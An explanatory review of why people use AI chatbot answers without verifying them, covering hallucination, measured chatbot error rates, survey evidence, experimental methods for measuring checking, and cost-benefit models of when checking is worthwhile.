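# Unverified use of AI answers under time pressure, stress and low motivation

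## What it means to rely on a chatbot answer without checking it

People who ask an AI chatbot a question often use the answer as it stands, without opening a source, redoing the calculation or asking someone who knows. For example, a student with an hour left before a history exam might ask a chatbot for a paragraph on the Corn Laws, the old British restrictions on imported grain, and paste it into her revision notes. The paragraph reads well and correctly dates the main Corn Law to 1815 and the start of the Irish famine to 1845, but it dates the repeal of the laws to 1848 instead of 1846.

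In under a minute, the student consulted the AI, accepted its answer, copied its text and failed to verify it. Verification means any act that tests an AI answer before someone uses it. People can do some of these four things without the others, though the four are usually treated as one. Another student might ask the same question and reject the answer. Someone else might believe the wrong date but write it down in their own words, or paste the whole paragraph and then compare every date with a textbook.

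Many people ask chatbots for information. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, about four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults said they use them for tasks at work. These figures don't show how many people check the answers.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user types. It builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Many chatbots now also search the web and draw on the pages they find, but the model still generates the sentences the user reads, and a false sentence can sound as plausible as a true one. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

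Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example with dates. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (The birthday is in autumn.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a two-part explanation, the first part of which concerns the initial training on text. Producing a valid statement is harder than judging whether one is valid, and the paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would misjudge validity. For some facts, no pattern helps with the judging. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once,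 a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The repeal of the Corn Laws appears in many texts, so it is a safer question than the birthday of a minor politician who opposed it. But the chatbot answers both in the same confident prose, and a reader who doesn't already know the subject can't tell which answer is more reliable.

The other part comes afterwards, when developers refine the model and grade it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 40% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned for high scores will guess. Its guesses will also be specific. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and a student making notes would much rather have the exact date.

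*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites other explanations for why chatbots give false answers. Xu and colleagues argue mathematically that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and other research finds that human raters, whose judgments steer later training, prefer answers that agree with them. But the paper also cites evidence that larger models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their internal confidence roughly matches how often they are right. The model therefore contains some of the information a reader needs to judge an answer, but its fluent prose doesn't reliably convey it.

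### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Reliance is a behaviour. A person relies on an AI answer when they act on it, write it down or hand it in. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system, and researchers normally measure it by asking people. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting an AI answer that is wrong. The student overrelied on the chatbot when she accepted the wrong repeal date, even if she would have said in a survey that she didn't trust chatbots.

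Trust and use tend to go together. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts trust in news from chatbots at 44% among people who use them and 17% among people who don't. But trust and use can also move in opposite directions. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and compared results from 17 of those countries with their survey from late 2022. In the full report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), employees' average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 over the two years, while the share who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. The two surveys used separate samples, so they can't show that any particular worker trusted AI less and used it more, but the results are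 still a good reason not to infer people's behaviour from their trust scores.

The student also accepted the 1815 date without checking it, and it was right. This is unverified reliance but not overreliance, and it saved her some time without causing an error of outcome. It is fair to criticize her method as relying on luck, but checking takes time. If one answer in ten is wrong and each check takes three minutes, she will spend half an hour for every error she catches, which is half of the time she has left. A sensible person can't be expected to check everything. Skipping a check is worrying when an error is likely or would do real damage, and a count of unchecked answers doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

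### Time pressure, stress and low motivation

The student has an hour, is probably anxious, and may be tired of the Corn Laws. These are different conditions, although people often describe them all as "being under pressure", and there is no reason to assume that they affect checking in the same way.

Time pressure means having less time for a task than a person would take if unhurried. It is a feature of the task, so someone can be under it and still be calm, as in a timed quiz that doesn't count towards a grade. Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands or threats that a person feels unable to meet. A deadline can cause it, and so can a hostile supervisor or an exam three weeks away. Low motivation means caring too little about getting the answer right to put effort into it. A student with a free afternoon and a compulsory module she dislikes has plenty of time and no stress,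 but may still paste in a chatbot's answer without checking it. A deadline can also raise motivation, since work due in an hour is hard to ignore.

Real cases mix time pressure, stress and low motivation, which makes people's own accounts hard to interpret. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. One participant reported using AI to save time and not having "much room to ponder over the result". The lack of room to ponder sounds like time pressure, but using AI to save time could equally be a preference for less work.

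Survey correlations have the same problem. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report that employees who feel more strain at work also report more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of .31. Strain therefore accounts statistically for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use between people. The strain might come from deadlines, workload or something else. Complacent use could also cause the strain, since careless use of AI leads to mistakes, which are stressful.

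### How often chatbots are wrong

The risk of relying on an unchecked answer depends on how often the answers are wrong. Questions about voting logistics, such as when the deadline is or where to go, are a useful test because they are ordinary and have definite answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterm elections. The firm Dewey Digital took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all the election questions, including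 those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

The rates behind the average vary widely. On the voting questions, Gardner puts the rate of wrong or outdated answers at one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed how well the test represents ordinary use. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, the company said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface, and the nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the public website.

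Tests on news produce higher figures. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 study by European public broadcasters, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any kind, often poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC round. In a test covered by Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error.

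The election figures range from 5% to 36% because the testers asked different questions and defined errors differently. The length of the answers probably matters too. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 18% of such answers will contain an error. A test that counts answers with at least one error can therefore produce an alarming error rate for a system that gets nearly every statement right. The student's paragraph is this kind of answer, mostly correct but with one wrong date.

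None of these rates carries over directly to her exam. Election rules and news change, and an outdated answer counts as wrong, but the date of the repeal is fixed. The error rate is probably lower for well-documented history, though perhaps not for obscure details. It also matters what she would have used instead. In the test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert NPR consulted, said a teacher whose students did that well with a traditional search engine would be ecstatic.

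### How many people say they don't check

The most widely quoted figure on unchecked use comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Among students who use AI for their studies, the figure was 76%. The 66% consists of 24% who said they do this "rarely" and 42% who said "sometimes" or more often, so it includes both workers who have done it once and workers who always do it. For students, the split is 27% and 49%. When asked about habits such as verifying accuracy before use, about half of each group said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always. Many people must therefore check AI output usually but not every time.

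Knowing more about AI doesn't obviously stop people from relying on its answers without checking them. Employees with some AI training were more likely than those without to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), a broad category that also includes breaking company policy. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people use AI. Trained employees were also more likely to say that they regularly engage critically with AI (53% against 40%).

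Two newer surveys report less checking. In April 2026 the security company F-Secure (2026) found that 29.9% of chatbot users regularly check the answers, 34.6% only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. Yet 89.5% said that checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a marketing company's press release on a survey of 2,127 US adults that same month, puts consistent checkers at only 17%, while 78.5% had made a real-life decision based on information from AI. Comparing these results with the Melbourne figures can't show whether checking has fallen since 2024, because the questions and samples differ too much. "Consistently", for example, is a stricter standard than "regularly". Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject.

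All of these are self-reports. People forget what they did and shade their answers to sound responsible, which is why the University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that even an anonymous survey may understate careless use. Click-through figures are also easy to misread. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines. But only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, so the 4% is roughly four or five in every ten chatbot news users. About half of those who click through said they want more detail, which doesn't necessarily mean they doubt the answer, although chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they click to verify.

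Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. Its researchers used automated classifiers to look for signs that users were evaluating Claude's answers in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When the conversation produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or some code, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question the model's reasoning (3.1 points) or notice missing context (5.2 points). One possible explanation is that polished output, such as a tidy paragraph for revision notes, looks finished. The researchers also suggest that some of this work may not depend on facts, and that users may test it where the classifiers can't detect it, as a student would if she closed the chat and checked her textbook.

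The surveys and chat logs cannot show how a deadline affects checking, because nobody set the deadline or compared hurried people with unhurried ones. That takes experiments, which need to measure the student's four steps separately because pressure could change one and leave the others alone. They should test whether people who are short of time, stressed or unmotivated consult the AI more often, accept more of its errors, copy more of its text, or check less of what it gives them.

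## How experiments measure whether people check

Researchers who study unchecked AI answers need to know whether a person checked each answer and whether they used it. Many experiments record only whether the person used the answer, and infer from that whether they checked it. This inference can be wrong. Suppose some students ask a chatbot 60 questions and it answers them all wrongly. They check 20 of the answers and catch the error in 15. They don't check the other 40, but reject 4 of them on a hunch.

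| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Not checked | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 41 | 19 | 60 |

The verification rate, the share of answers that the students observably checked, is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The follow rate, the share they adopted, is 41 out of 60, or 68%. The follow rate happens to be close to the share of unchecked answers, 67%, because the students accepted five answers they had checked and rejected almost as many, four, that they hadn't. If they had checked all 60 answers carelessly and caught 19 errors, the follow rate would still be 68%.

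For wrong answers, the follow rate depends on the verification rate (*v*), the share of checks that catch the error (*c*) and the share of unchecked answers that people reject anyway (*h*):

$$\text{follow rate} = v(1-c) + (1-v)(1-h)$$

In the example, *v* is about 33%, *c* is 75% and *h* is 10%. Suppose a deadline raises the follow rate to 80%. The students might be checking less, with *v* down to about 15%. Or they might be checking as often but so hastily that *c* drops to 40%. A reminder to check could help students who have stopped checking, but it would do little for students who open the textbook and misread it.

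### Seeded errors

The most common way to measure overreliance is to plant wrong answers, called seeded errors, in the AI's output and count how often people adopt them. When someone rejects the AI's answer and gives a different one, researchers call it an override, which can be right or wrong.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) planted errors in a simulated prescribing system. The technology is older than a chatbot, but the study is a clear example of the method. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. In a third of the cases, the software correctly warned about it. In another third, the software missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one. In the remaining third, the alerts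 were switched off, and the students knew this.

With faulty alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of cases and left out the safe medicine, as the false warning advised, in 64%. Students also made some of these errors without alerts, so only the difference between the two conditions can be attributed to the software. Without alerts, they missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases, so the faulty software accounts for about 29 of the 78 percentage points. They left out a comparable safe medicine in only 7% of cases without alerts, so the software accounts for nearly all of the errors of that kind.

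Researchers also need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because a combined score can rise without people becoming measurably better at telling the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, which rewards following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

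Seeded errors show what people did with a wrong answer but not why. A student who rejects 1848 as the date of the Corn Laws' repeal may have opened a textbook, remembered the right date or simply distrusted the paragraph.

### Answers before and after advice

In a judge–advisor design, people answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a similar design. The first answer helps show whether someone whose final answer matches the AI's followed its advice or already agreed with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports both how often people's final answers match the AI's (the agreement fraction) and how often people adopt its advice after first disagreeing (the switch fraction), whether or not the advice was right.

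When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate available. The weight of advice measures how far the second estimate moves towards the AI's. If a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 50% and the pathologist settles on 45%, the estimate has moved 15 of the 20 points, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The measure is undefined when the first answer already equals the advice, and it doesn't distinguish between moving towards a right number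 and moving towards a wrong one. The two-week gap also adds noise, since a pathologist's estimate might change in that time without any advice.

For questions with right and wrong answers, many researchers now use a pair of ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right}}$$

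$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps their own right answer}}{\text{cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong}}$$

Suppose a student answers 40 questions, seeing the AI's answer after giving her own. On ten of them, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer on six of those ten, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. On another eight, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her answer on six of those eight, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. The other 22 questions don't count toward either measure.

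Experimenters need both ratios to tell whether people can distinguish good AI advice from bad or are simply willing to follow it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, at about 0 to 33 points for the gain and 1 to 25 for the loss. Reporting only the first ratio could have made the examples look like an improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis. It proposes defining reliance only as the probability that someone follows the AI, and separately measuring how much they lose by failing to tell good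 recommendations from bad.

The bigger problem for the study of checking is that the 22 questions that don't count include those where the student and the chatbot make the same mistake. If the student vaguely thinks that Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1848 and the chatbot gives the same wrong date, she will probably accept it and feel more confident. The older measure of overreliance, which counts accepted wrong answers, includes this case, but the two ratios leave it out. Rosbach and colleagues call this kind of shared mistake false confirmation, and they found that pathologists moved closer to the AI's estimate when it mirrored their own earlier mistake.

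A judge–advisor design also changes the behaviour it measures, because participants must commit to an answer before they see the advice and so have something to compare it with. Students often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet. The design still doesn't record whether participants check the advice, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one may have weighed the evidence or simply deferred.

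### Counting the evidence people open

Experimenters can observe checking directly by hiding the relevant evidence behind clicks and logging which pieces people open. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, credit this approach to Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). In both studies, participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds.

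The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needs in order to confirm each diagnosis. A simple fault takes two readings and a harder one takes three or four. The hardest also require the participant to intervene in the system and watch what happens. This gives a score for each diagnosis:

$$\text{share of evidence sampled} = \frac{\text{necessary checks carried out}}{\text{necessary checks}}$$

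A score of 0 means the participant ordered the repair without looking at anything relevant, and a score of 1 means they did everything the check required.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (also 2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran the experiment with 23 engineering students. On average, the students opened 60% of the relevant readings. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. These students had checked less during the earlier, correct diagnoses, opening about half of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. But a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to recognize the error.

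Failed checks were even more common in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. Its participants were more diligent, opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people using an aid followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the evidence against it. These 11 belong in the "checked" row and "accepted" column of the table at the start of this section. They probably didn't lack the knowledge to spot the error, because 13 of 14 people working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Manzey and colleagues describe the failure as looking but not seeing. This fits the logs, in which people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while people who missed it kept to their usual pace.

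The same thing happens with medicines. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses the log of a built-in drug reference from Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, excluding the cases with interruptions. The students opened at least one entry in 65% of cases. Of the 120 students, 34 did so in every case and 11 never did. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when they had faulty alerts than when they had none, and those who didn't open it were more likely to miss the danger. But 46% of the students who opened the entry for a medicine that had set off a false warning still obeyed the warning.

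Of the measures here, this one comes closest to a true verification rate, but it only works when the experimenters control every source and know exactly which ones settle the question. They can't do that for a history paragraph, because the student could check the repeal date in any of a hundred books or ask her teacher. The method also doesn't account for what people already know. A student who knows that the date was 1846 doesn't need to open anything.

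### Clicks on sources and time spent on them

Many chatbots link to their sources, so researchers can log whether people click the links and how long they stay on the linked pages. This is a less exact version of the same method, because nobody has worked out which pages a proper check would require. A click also doesn't prove that someone is checking, since people may click to read more.

Time spent on sources gives some indication of whether people check, but it is easy to misread. In the prescribing experiment, among cases where students opened the drug reference at all, they spent 34% of their time in it when they had no alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. The faulty alerts seem to have replaced some checking. But students spent the least time in the reference when the alerts were correct, and they also missed the fewest dangerous medicines then, so less time on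 sources isn't always a sign of carelessness. Students who missed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, and those who caught it spent 28.4%. The difference is statistically significant, but it is far too small for anyone to judge from time alone whether a particular student checked properly.

People can also check faster without checking less thoroughly. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, one version of the aid carried out the repair itself once the participant approved. Participants with this version spent less time before approving than those whose aid only gave a diagnosis, but they opened just as much of the necessary evidence for all except the most complex faults. Someone who measured only time would have concluded that they checked less for every kind of fault.

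### Pasted text and word overlap

Other measures record copying. Software can log each time a person pastes text from the chat window into a document, how much they paste, and whether they edit it afterwards. A paste log misses text that people retype, and it doesn't show whether they checked the text elsewhere before or after pasting it.

Text overlap avoids the retyping problem by comparing the finished work with the AI's text. It is the share of the person's words, or of their word sequences, that also appear in what the AI wrote:

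$$\text{text overlap} = \frac{\text{the person's sequences of } n \text{ words that also appear in the AI text}}{\text{all the person's sequences of } n \text{ words}}$$

Suppose the chatbot writes "Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1848 after the Irish famine began", and the student notes "Corn Laws repealed in 1848 after the Irish famine". All nine of her words appear in the chatbot's sentence, so the single-word overlap is 100%. Only four of her seven three-word sequences appear there, so the three-word overlap is 57%. Researchers who report overlap therefore need to give the sequence length, because longer sequences pick out verbatim copying, while single words also pick up shared vocabulary, such as the "corn" and "laws" that any two people writing about the Corn Laws will use.

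Neither version measures whether the student checked the answer. If she looks up the date, the only wrong detail, and changes it to 1846, her single-word overlap is still 89%. If she writes "Repeal came in 1848", her three-word overlap is zero, but she has repeated the error. Kreijkes and colleagues used an overlap measure on students' notes, where the amount of copying is itself of interest.

### Logs of real chats

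Laboratory participants know they are being studied, whereas a chatbot company's logs record what people do when they are working for themselves. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index used classifiers to mark whether each of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. Users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, the lowest rate of the 11. They questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%. They checked facts in 5.5% of the conversations that produced a finished piece of work and 9.2% of the others, a 3.7-point gap that is large given how rare fact-checking was overall.

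The 8.7% is the share of conversations in which the classifiers found at least one check. A conversation may contain dozens of answers, so the figure overstates how often people check individual answers. The classifiers also miss any checks made outside the chat, which biases the figure in the other direction. It is impossible to tell from the logs which error is larger.

The sample is also selective. Anthropic kept only substantive conversations with several exchanges, which excludes students who ask one question and paste the answer, although this research is about users like them. Within the sample, users questioned the model's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they refined its work over several rounds and in 3.2% of the others. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation partly because of this difference. More engaged users may well be more critical, but longer conversations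 also give users more opportunities to object. The logs also don't record whether the user was in a hurry.

### Questionnaires

Much student work has no answer key, and this is the best argument for simply asking people how they use AI. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, point out that follow rates presuppose a recommendation that is right or wrong, whereas a student drafting an essay with a chatbot is shaping a text over many rounds. Their Generative AI Reliance Types Scale has 20 statements, which students rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It distinguishes four kinds of reliance:

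- Strategic: using AI deliberately and evaluating what it produces.
- Instrumental: handing over surface tasks such as editing, for efficiency.
- Dependent: outsourcing the work wholesale and accepting the output uncritically.
- Dialogic: developing the text in conversation with the AI.

Hossain and Nawmi tested the scale on 382 undergraduates at a US university and interviewed 14 of them. A model with five groups of statements fitted the students' answers better than the simpler alternatives did. In this model, strategic reliance split into deliberate use and critical evaluation. Critical evaluation and dependent reliance were also separate dimensions, so a survey on checking can't infer a high score for evaluation from a low score for dependence.

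Hossain and Nawmi sorted 382 students by their highest score, and only 17 came out as mainly dependent. They intend the sorting to describe the sample, not as a diagnosis. It is hard to know whether few students rely on AI in this way or few will agree with statements that say they do. Interviews can show that students understand the statements as intended, but not that they behave as they say.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured reliance on an AI system both by questionnaire and by whether participants followed its advice when making decisions. The two measures had a correlation of .425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in following the advice. That is enough to compare large groups but not to predict what any one student does. People who reported more reliance also used the underlying evidence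 less and the AI's own explanations more, which suggests that reading an explanation can feel like checking even though it does not independently test the answer.

### Three traps in reading the results

A follow rate counts only the people who consulted the AI, so it can fall even as more people adopt the AI's wrong answers. Suppose 100 students face a question that the chatbot gets wrong. With plenty of time, 40 consult it and 32 adopt its answer, a follow rate of 80%. Under a deadline, 80 consult it and 56 adopt its answer, a follow rate of 70%. The deadline has probably also changed the mix of students who consult the chatbot, by adding some who would otherwise have worked the answer out and who are better at spotting a mistake. This problem arises whenever participants are free to ignore the AI, as they were in Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender. Studies can address it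 by also reporting the consultation rate and the share of all participants who adopted the AI's wrong answer.

Many scoring systems mark people wrong if they run out of time, which can look like more overreliance on AI. Suppose that 60 of 100 unhurried people adopt a wrong AI answer and 40 give the right one. Under a strict time limit, 48 of 100 adopt the wrong answer, 32 give the right one and 20 don't finish. The error rate rises from 60% to 68%, but in both groups 60% of the people who answered adopted the wrong answer, so the whole increase comes from blank answers. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, avoided this problem in a study of how people judge hotel reviews with AI advice. Participants had 30 seconds to earn a bonus for a right answer, but they could still respond after that, as the clock counted into negative numbers.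 The drawback is that this design penalizes slow answers without preventing them, so the time pressure is milder than in an exam that ends when time runs out.

Experiments differ in how often the AI is wrong. Haduong and Smith's AI was about 86% accurate in testing, but they picked the 24 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, half of the cases with alerts had faulty ones, although the students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate. Manzey and colleagues' aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its only false one. If a check takes three minutes and always works, catching an error takes six minutes of checking when the AI is wrong half the time, and nearly an hour when it is wrong once in 19. Skipping checks is therefore a much worse policy in the first case. A long run of correct answers may also make people less attentive. As Manzey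 and colleagues' aid kept giving correct diagnoses, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary.

Experimenters use so many errors because they need many responses to wrong advice to detect the effect of a deadline. Haduong and Smith got 12 such responses from each of their 302 participants, or about 3,600 in all, while Manzey and colleagues got one from each of 42 people. With only 42 responses, only a very large effect could be distinguished from chance. An experiment in which the AI errs half the time can therefore be a good way to compare hurried people with unhurried ones, but its follow rate is a poor estimate of how often people accept errors from a chatbot that is usually right.

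## Why people skip a check

People may skip a check because they decide, however quickly, that it isn't worth the trouble. Or checking may not occur to them, because the answer looks finished and nothing in it seems wrong. An observer couldn't tell which was true of a student who pastes in an AI's paragraph on the Corn Laws without checking it. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about what would make her open the textbook.

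### Weighing the cost against the benefit

On the cost–benefit account, people check an answer when the check is worth more to them than it costs. A simple version of the rule is to check if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch and correct the error, *L* is the loss from using a wrong answer, and *c* now stands for the time and effort a check takes. Suppose the student thinks the chatbot gets one date in ten wrong, a look at her textbook would fix a wrong date 80% of the time, and a wrong date in the exam would be as bad as losing an hour of revision. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes to her and takes three, so she should make it.

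| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* (minutes) | Benefit | *c* (minutes) | Check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unhurried | 0.1 | 0.8 | 60 | 4.8 | 3 | Yes |
| A deadline doubles the value of a minute now | 0.1 | 0.8 | 60 | 4.8 | 6 | No |
| Stress halves the chance of catching the error | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60 | 2.4 | 3 | No |
| Indifference halves the loss | 0.1 | 0.8 | 30 | 2.4 | 3 | No |
| Unhurried, with a more reliable chatbot | 0.02 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.96 | 3 | No |

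The deadline, the stress or the indifference alone is enough to make the student skip the check. Checking is worthwhile only if the chatbot's error rate is above *c* / (*d* × *L*), which is about 6% for the unhurried student and 12.5% for the student under the deadline. If the chatbot gets only one date in 50 wrong (2%), even a calm and interested student with a free afternoon should skip the check.

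These numbers are invented, and students don't calculate probabilities when they revise. The rule only illustrates how quite different pressures could have the same result. The result also depends on when the student loses the time. The deadline row assumes that the check takes time before the exam and the error takes time after it. If the error would also take time before the exam, say because she had to redo a timeline built around the wrong date, the deadline would double both sides and the decision wouldn't change. Deadlines also often come with higher stakes. If the exam raises *L* to 90, the check is worth 7.2 minutes, and she should make it even if it counts as 6 minutes of her time.

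*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI, includes two factors that the simple rule leaves out, the work of correcting an error and the depth of the check. If correcting an error takes the student 20 minutes, it adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes to the expected time for checking, and the check is only just worthwhile. A quick look catches obvious errors, while redoing a calculation or asking an expert catches more but takes more effort. The model also produces sudden jumps, which the paper attributes to the effort of checking itself and not to its particular formulas.

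The student also must guess *p*, and the chatbot's prose may mislead her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. If fluency makes her guess 2% when *p* is 10%, she will skip a check that was worth making, even though she weighed it correctly given her guess.

Knowing the true error rate wouldn't solve the problem entirely. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out alone. If *P* is the chance of being right, the person does best to accept when

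$$P_{\text{AI}} \geq P_{\text{human}} - \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{reward} + \text{penalty}}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of working it out feels like losing 2. The effort then offsets a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right 82% of the time, because the extra 8 points of accuracy aren't worth the work. Higher stakes shrink the accuracy gap worth accepting, but it disappears only if working out the answer feels effortless.

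In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38% of participants said they always verify chatbot answers and 51% said they do so selectively. A quarter said their checking depended on the likely consequences of an error. One participant was more likely to check if a mistake would matter more, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. These reasons fit the rule fairly well, but people can come up with sensible reasons for a habit after the fact, so experiments that vary the burden of checking or the consequences of an error are better evidence.

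### Experiments that changed the cost or the stakes

In an early test, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants could accept the suggestion or trace the route themselves, which is far more work in a large maze than in a small one. They accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10), as the cost–benefit account predicts.

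Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, this route went through a wall, so they could check it by following a line instead of solving the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes, but in the hardest ones (50 by 50), where it saved the most work, people accepted fewer wrong exits. Other participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which is tedious to follow, and they accepted more errors than people who saw the highlighting. An exploratory analysis found no difference between the written routes and no explanation.

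Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the pay, giving 114 people 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate, but the highlighted route had a larger estimated effect than this fifty-fold rise in pay. In another experiment, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation with the AI's suggestion. They gave up about 2 cents more per maze for a highlighted route than for a written one, which is a rough estimate of what the saved effort was worth to them.

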